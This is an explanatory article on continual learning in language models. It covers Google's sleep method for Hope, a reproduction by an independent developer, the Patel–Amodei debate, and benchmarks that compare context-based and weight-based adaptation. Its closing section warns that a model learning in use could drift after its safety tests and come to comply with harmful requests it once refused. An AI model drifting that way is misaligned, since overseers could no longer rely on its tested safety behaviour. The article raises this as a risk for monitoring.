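SDFT, which performed best in the comparison of eight updating methods, also has a model learn from its own predictions. But SDFT keeps the model the same size, whereas sleep adds new weights for new knowledge and leaves the old ones unchanged. The sleep paper doesn't compare the two directly.

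The extra room is also finite, because in practice the additional weights exist from the start and the software switches them on when needed. A fast block can pass its knowledge to a slower one and clear its experts. The slowest block can't do this, so its experts would presumably fill up eventually.

### Dreaming: practice material written by the model

In the second stage of sleep, dreaming, the model writes practice texts about what it has recently learned. The router adds a random expert while the model writes, to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the texts that would change the weights most, and a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy then does better on a test, the software rewards the text that trained it, and the model learns to write more texts like it. Dreaming builds on SEAL, an earlier method by Adam Zweiger and colleagues.

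Behrouz and colleagues describe dreaming as self-improvement without human supervision. However, the reward requires a test of whether the copy improved, and a chatbot has no such test when a user mentions a nut allergy.

The experiment measured how well dreaming stores facts. A model received short passages and later answered questions about them without seeing them again. The scores are the percentage of correct answers, first with one passage at a time and then with 200 passages learned together.

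| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Model that never saw the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Training on the passages alone | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the gain came from dreaming, since without it sleep scored only a few points above plain training. Choosing the texts by their effect on the weights and adding random experts each contributed less than two points. The test measured only whether the model learned the new facts, not what it lost in the process.

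In one test, sleep and SEAL each had five attempts at eight visual puzzles. Sleep succeeded in 32 of the 40 attempts (80%) and SEAL in 29 (72.5%), which is a small difference.

### Does sleep reduce forgetting?

The class-incremental and language tests matter more for this question. The sleep paper covers both, using consolidation without dreaming, with the same three datasets and the same Llama models as the nested learning paper. It also reports that Hope with sleep did better than plain Hope. The nested learning paper did not contain this comparison, which suggests that the sleep paper includes new runs. But the sleep paper again plots the accuracies without listing them, and it often calls the version with sleep "Hope" as well, so readers can't confirm the new runs or the size of the improvement from its text.

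The language test followed the earlier design, and the version with three stages of consolidation again did best, nearly matching its own one-language scores. Two other methods, ordinary fine-tuning and Cartridges (which compresses a text into a reusable memory), each scored below the ordinary Llama on at least one language. Google Research presented the results in an October 2026 post, *The sleep framework*. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, reports almost no loss of performance across several stages of language learning.

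The extra capacity is supposed to prevent forgetting, but Behrouz and colleagues tested its contribution only on competition mathematics. Consolidation raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME, an American contest, from 73.8% to 79.2%. Without the added experts, the score reached 78.2%, and the experts also added only about one point on two other contests. Removing the imitation exercise had a larger effect on the 2024 AIME, lowering the score to 76.8%. Running the class-incremental test without the new experts would give much better evidence of whether they protect old knowledge.

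Sleep was also a quarter as efficient as ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of training steps, but ordinary fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores.

### Code and independent reproductions

An independent developer, smallhours19, rebuilt the architecture from the nested learning paper and reports in *HOPE* that Google has not released official code or weights. The rebuilt model has 30.6 million weights, less than a fortieth as many as Google's 1.3-billion-weight version, and trains in about seven hours on a single graphics processor. Its memory blocks update every 512, 1,024 and 2,048 bytes of text. The developer had to make some choices that the paper leaves open and add measures to keep training stable.

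In a test with 40 examples, the small model recalled hidden items better than a control. On texts four times as long as those it was trained on, its listed loss rises from 1.66 to 1.96 bits per byte, which means somewhat worse predictions, although smallhours19 calls the loss flat. The published results cover language modeling and recall, but not learning a series of tasks.

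## Do these designs learn continually, or only manage context?

The answer depends partly on what "continual learning" means, and researchers use the term loosely. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, apply it even to reading one long text, because the model has to take in new evidence without damaging what it stored earlier. The definition in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) requires something that persists, either the weights or the harness (the software and saved text around the model). The differences in wording reflect a practical disagreement about whether an AI system can learn a job as a person does while its weights stay fixed.

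### The case that notes are not enough

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described the problem in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to clean up transcripts and pick out clips. The models did a passable job, but unlike the podcast's human editors, they didn't get better with practice. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, which wouldn't teach anyone to play however good the notes became.

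Patel grants that models learn within a session. After Patel rewrote a bad paragraph, a model's suggestions for the next one improved, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Summarizing the session only partly solves this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would sometimes undo an optimization because the summary had left out the reason for it.

The essay on the continual learning "overhang" gives a more specific reason to change the weights. In-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas new weights could hold concepts it lacked. This is a conjecture, and the essay also takes the opposing view seriously, noting that airplanes fly without flapping their wings.

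Test-time training in its usual form doesn't count as continual learning if the learning has to last. Behrouz and colleagues classify it as "parametric in-context learning", meaning that the model stores what it learns in its weights but loses it when the context ends. The description also fits Titans, Behrouz's own earlier design. Tandon and colleagues say test-time training shares the high-level goal of continual learning but is more personal, because the model adapts to the single text or problem it is given. They contrast this with a chatbot that its developer fine-tunes every hour on the latest news, so that every user gets the same updated model.

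### The case that context is enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the other side in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said that ordinary training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Training supplies broad skills, and the context window supplies the details of a particular job. A person would need days or weeks to read a million words, and a new engineer might take six months to get to know a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context.

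Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code records much of what a newcomer has to learn. A video editor's sense of what an audience enjoys may not be written down anywhere. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable system could work it out from past edits and viewers' comments, and by asking the staff. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model can recover such knowledge from text. Nobody has tested this on a job lasting six months.

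They also disagreed about long contexts. Patel noted that people report worse performance as the context grows. Amodei suggested this may happen when a developer trains a model on shorter texts than it later has to handle, and he called longer contexts an engineering problem. Even so, he said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

External notes also have limits. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which summarizing a full context, known as compaction, lost 60% of the facts. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a store of notes either keeps growing or has to be compressed, which risks losing something important. They also see problems with learning in the weights, because frequent updates cause forgetting and a separate neural memory that keeps updating just moves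 the forgetting to another part of the system.

Their proposal combines the two. A long-term memory outside the main model would record new experience immediately, and the model would use that memory through in-context learning. Occasional training would then transfer general lessons from the memory into the model's weights. The sleep method for Hope is similar, but its fast memory is also made of weights.

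### A difference of degree

Although Behrouz and colleagues judge test-time training strictly, they reject a sharp line between training and use. They describe a model's original training as in-context learning, with all the training data as the context. In their view, every model learns continually, even while it reads a prompt, but what it learns may never reach a part of the model that lasts.

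Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay, also sees a difference of degree. People learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which Greenblatt compares to reinforcement learning, where training strengthens behavior that earned a high score. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. In another reply, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027* imagines companies fine-tuning a model on its recent work every week and eventually every day. Each update would be an ordinary training run, but to the customer the model would seem to learn on the job.

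Patel expects gradual progress as well. In a December 2025 follow-up for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

### Eight methods on changing tasks

If the difference is one of degree, experiments can measure it. The broadest attempt is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, which defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes. Its researchers compared these methods:

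| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The model's standing instructions |
| ACE | A playbook of advice |
| SFT (ordinary fine-tuning) | All the weights, using correct answers |
| SDFT | All the weights, while staying close to the model's earlier predictions |
| GRPO | All the weights, by reinforcing the better of the model's own attempts |
| SDPO | All the weights, using pairs of better and worse attempts |
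| Cartridges | A compressed memory that the model loads before each question |
| In-Place TTT | Fast weights during reading, plus some ordinary training between stages |

The researchers measure forward transfer, the effect of earlier training, and backward transfer, the effect of later training. Suppose a model answers 50% of finance questions correctly at the start, 55% after training on software tools, 80% after training on finance, and 52% after training on biology. For finance, forward transfer is +5 points (from 50 to 55) and backward transfer is −28 (from 80 to 52). The model has forgotten nearly all it learned about finance, which is roughly what happened with GEPA.

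In that test of three unrelated subjects, the methods that trained the model toward its own outputs performed best. SDPO and SDFT both ended with higher scores than the original model in finance and biology. Scores for Cartridges and In-Place TTT stayed flat or fell.

The Wikipedia test had three stages, each of which used 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. A further 50 facts that had not changed tested for damage to existing knowledge. GEPA learned the most, reaching 24% on the changed facts by the last stage, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 32% to 26%. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 30% to 15%. GRPO did best among the methods that train all the weights, gaining an average of 1.6 points on the changed facts with no matching loss on the unchanged ones.

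These numbers call for caution, partly because the test had only 50 questions, so each one is worth two points. GEPA also had an advantage because it selected its instructions by their score on a validation set that included changed facts. If the 50 test facts were not among the 500 training facts, the other methods could not have learned the new answers from their training.

Many of the "changes" were also just reformatting or other edits that contained no new fact. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the damage to unchanged facts disappeared. SFT and SDFT now neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones. GRPO and SDPO improved, both scoring about 0.22 in the last stage. In SDPO's case, the untouched model scored 0.17. The apparent trade-off between learning new facts and keeping old ones therefore came largely from bad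 test data.

**Company filings.** The model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its stock would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Training went year by year from 2015 to 2020, with about 500 reports per year. The unmodified model was right about half the time, the same as chance. SDFT stayed near 50% on past years but rose to about 62% on future ones, and Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years. In-Place TTT ranged from 34.5% to 51.5%, with a mean of 46.9%.

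The 62% accuracy is weak evidence because it comes from only 50 test reports. Testing ended with 2020, so that was the only future year left after training on 2019. The model got 31 answers right, compared with an expected 25 from guessing. If most stocks moved in the same direction that year, a model could also score well by giving the same answer every time.

### Do the web tasks support notes?

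The web tasks are the comparison's best evidence for leaving the weights unchanged. Each task was a series of steps in an app such as Gmail, each depending on the one before. For instance, the model had to create a label, rename it, and apply it to a particular email. Software checked the state of the app after each step, and the task counted as a success only if every step worked.

Only two of the eight methods were included, and they used different models. ACE ran on Qwen3-32B, four times the size of the model in the other tests. Its playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning was tested on Qwen3-8B, which had never completed a chain of three or more steps before the training. Afterwards it completed 40% of three-step chains and 20% of five-step chains. But it learned from larger models' successful runs, so this was closer to teaching than to learning from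 experience.

The playbook's gain is evidence that notes can improve performance without changing the weights, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned a general skill from them. The researchers wrote the playbook from about 25 to 30 chains and held none back for a separate test, so it may have contained advice about the same tasks they later used for scoring. Fine-tuning helped too, so the result doesn't show that notes work better than training. Almost no ten-step chains succeeded with either method.

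The same tasks also cast some doubt on long context as a solution. On five-step Gmail chains, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which has a window of a million tokens, succeeded 7% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 128,000, succeeded 23% of the time, so window size was evidently not the main problem. Both models are old, and Flash-Lite was a budget model even when new, so newer models may use their context much better.

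### What the flat results for In-Place TTT mean

The software reset In-Place TTT's fast weights after every input, so whatever they stored from one annual report was gone before the next. The method's poor result is therefore not a fair basis for judging test-time training in general. The researchers included it because of these resets, as a reference point for updates that affect only one input.

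The model's other weights did carry over. Between stages, the researchers trained the model in the ordinary way for 50 steps on all the material so far, which could have taught it something lasting. The flat scores therefore reflect that brief training as much as the fast weights. A better test would keep the fast weights from one input to the next and measure whether the model improved or started to forget.

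The comparison also left out Titans and Hope, so it contains no evidence about memory that fades selectively or blocks that update at different speeds. The methods that changed all the weights took only about 16 gradient steps per stage, and a different amount of training might change their ranking. The researchers warn that larger models, or models that reason before answering, could behave differently.

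### Experience in the context and in the weights

Two other experiments from 2026 favor context, at least for learning to work in one environment. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on realistic tasks where earlier experience should help with later ones. Simply keeping past interactions in the context worked better than using software designed to manage memory. But the models often failed to reuse what they had learned, or relied too heavily on their latest observations.

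Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues compared the two routes directly in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026). They gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in each of four environments. The model tried each task 16 times and learned only from its own attempts and the feedback on them. The researchers scored the attempts at each task before the model could learn from them, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

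The "context" method in the table put complete records of past successes into the model's context, up to a fixed limit. The "weights" method used GRPO to train a small add-on to the model. The numbers are success rates in percent.

| Environment | No learning | Weights | Context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in a Python library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
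| Taking measurements in a simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Correcting database queries | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Updating only the context gained about 21 points, and updating only the weights gained about 8. Doing both gained just 2.2 points more than this version of the context method alone, a difference that could be due to chance. However, Mirtaheri and colleagues tried four ways of choosing what to keep in the context, and adding GRPO raised the average for all four, by as much as 6.3 points. The kind of training also matters, since SDPO alone lowered the average slightly, though Mirtaheri and colleagues implemented it differently from the July researchers.

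The two routes had different effects. With past attempts in its context, the model stopped looking up documentation it had already seen and finished sooner. But it also became careless, and in the database tasks it increasingly submitted answers without running a single query to check them. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking while keeping lookups low. When splitting an electricity bill among roommates, for example, the model with context alone sent the payment requests and finished, but with GRPO added it read the requests back before finishing.

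These results are good evidence for Amodei's view that a model can learn a lot about a workplace from its context. But the best context method stopped accepting new records once its allowance was full, so the model learned nothing from later tasks. The alternative, dropping the oldest records to make room, is a form of forgetting. Each series also had only 21 to 44 tasks, far fewer than an employee handles in six months. Mirtaheri and colleagues didn't test whether the weight updates damaged the model's other abilities, which is the usual concern with changing weights.

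### Safety tests on a model that keeps changing

Lasting weight changes would also make safety tests less reliable. Developers test a model before release, and the results stay relevant partly because the weights don't change afterwards. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that a model that learns in use could drift from the behavior its developer tested. A model might reliably refuse a harmful request at release, then learn to interpret the same request differently and comply. The essay predicts that developers will rely more on monitoring models in use and on limiting what the learning process can change. Saved notes can alter a model's behavior too, but a tester can read them, delete them and run the test again. Fast weights are much harder to read, although resetting them after each text prevents lasting changes.
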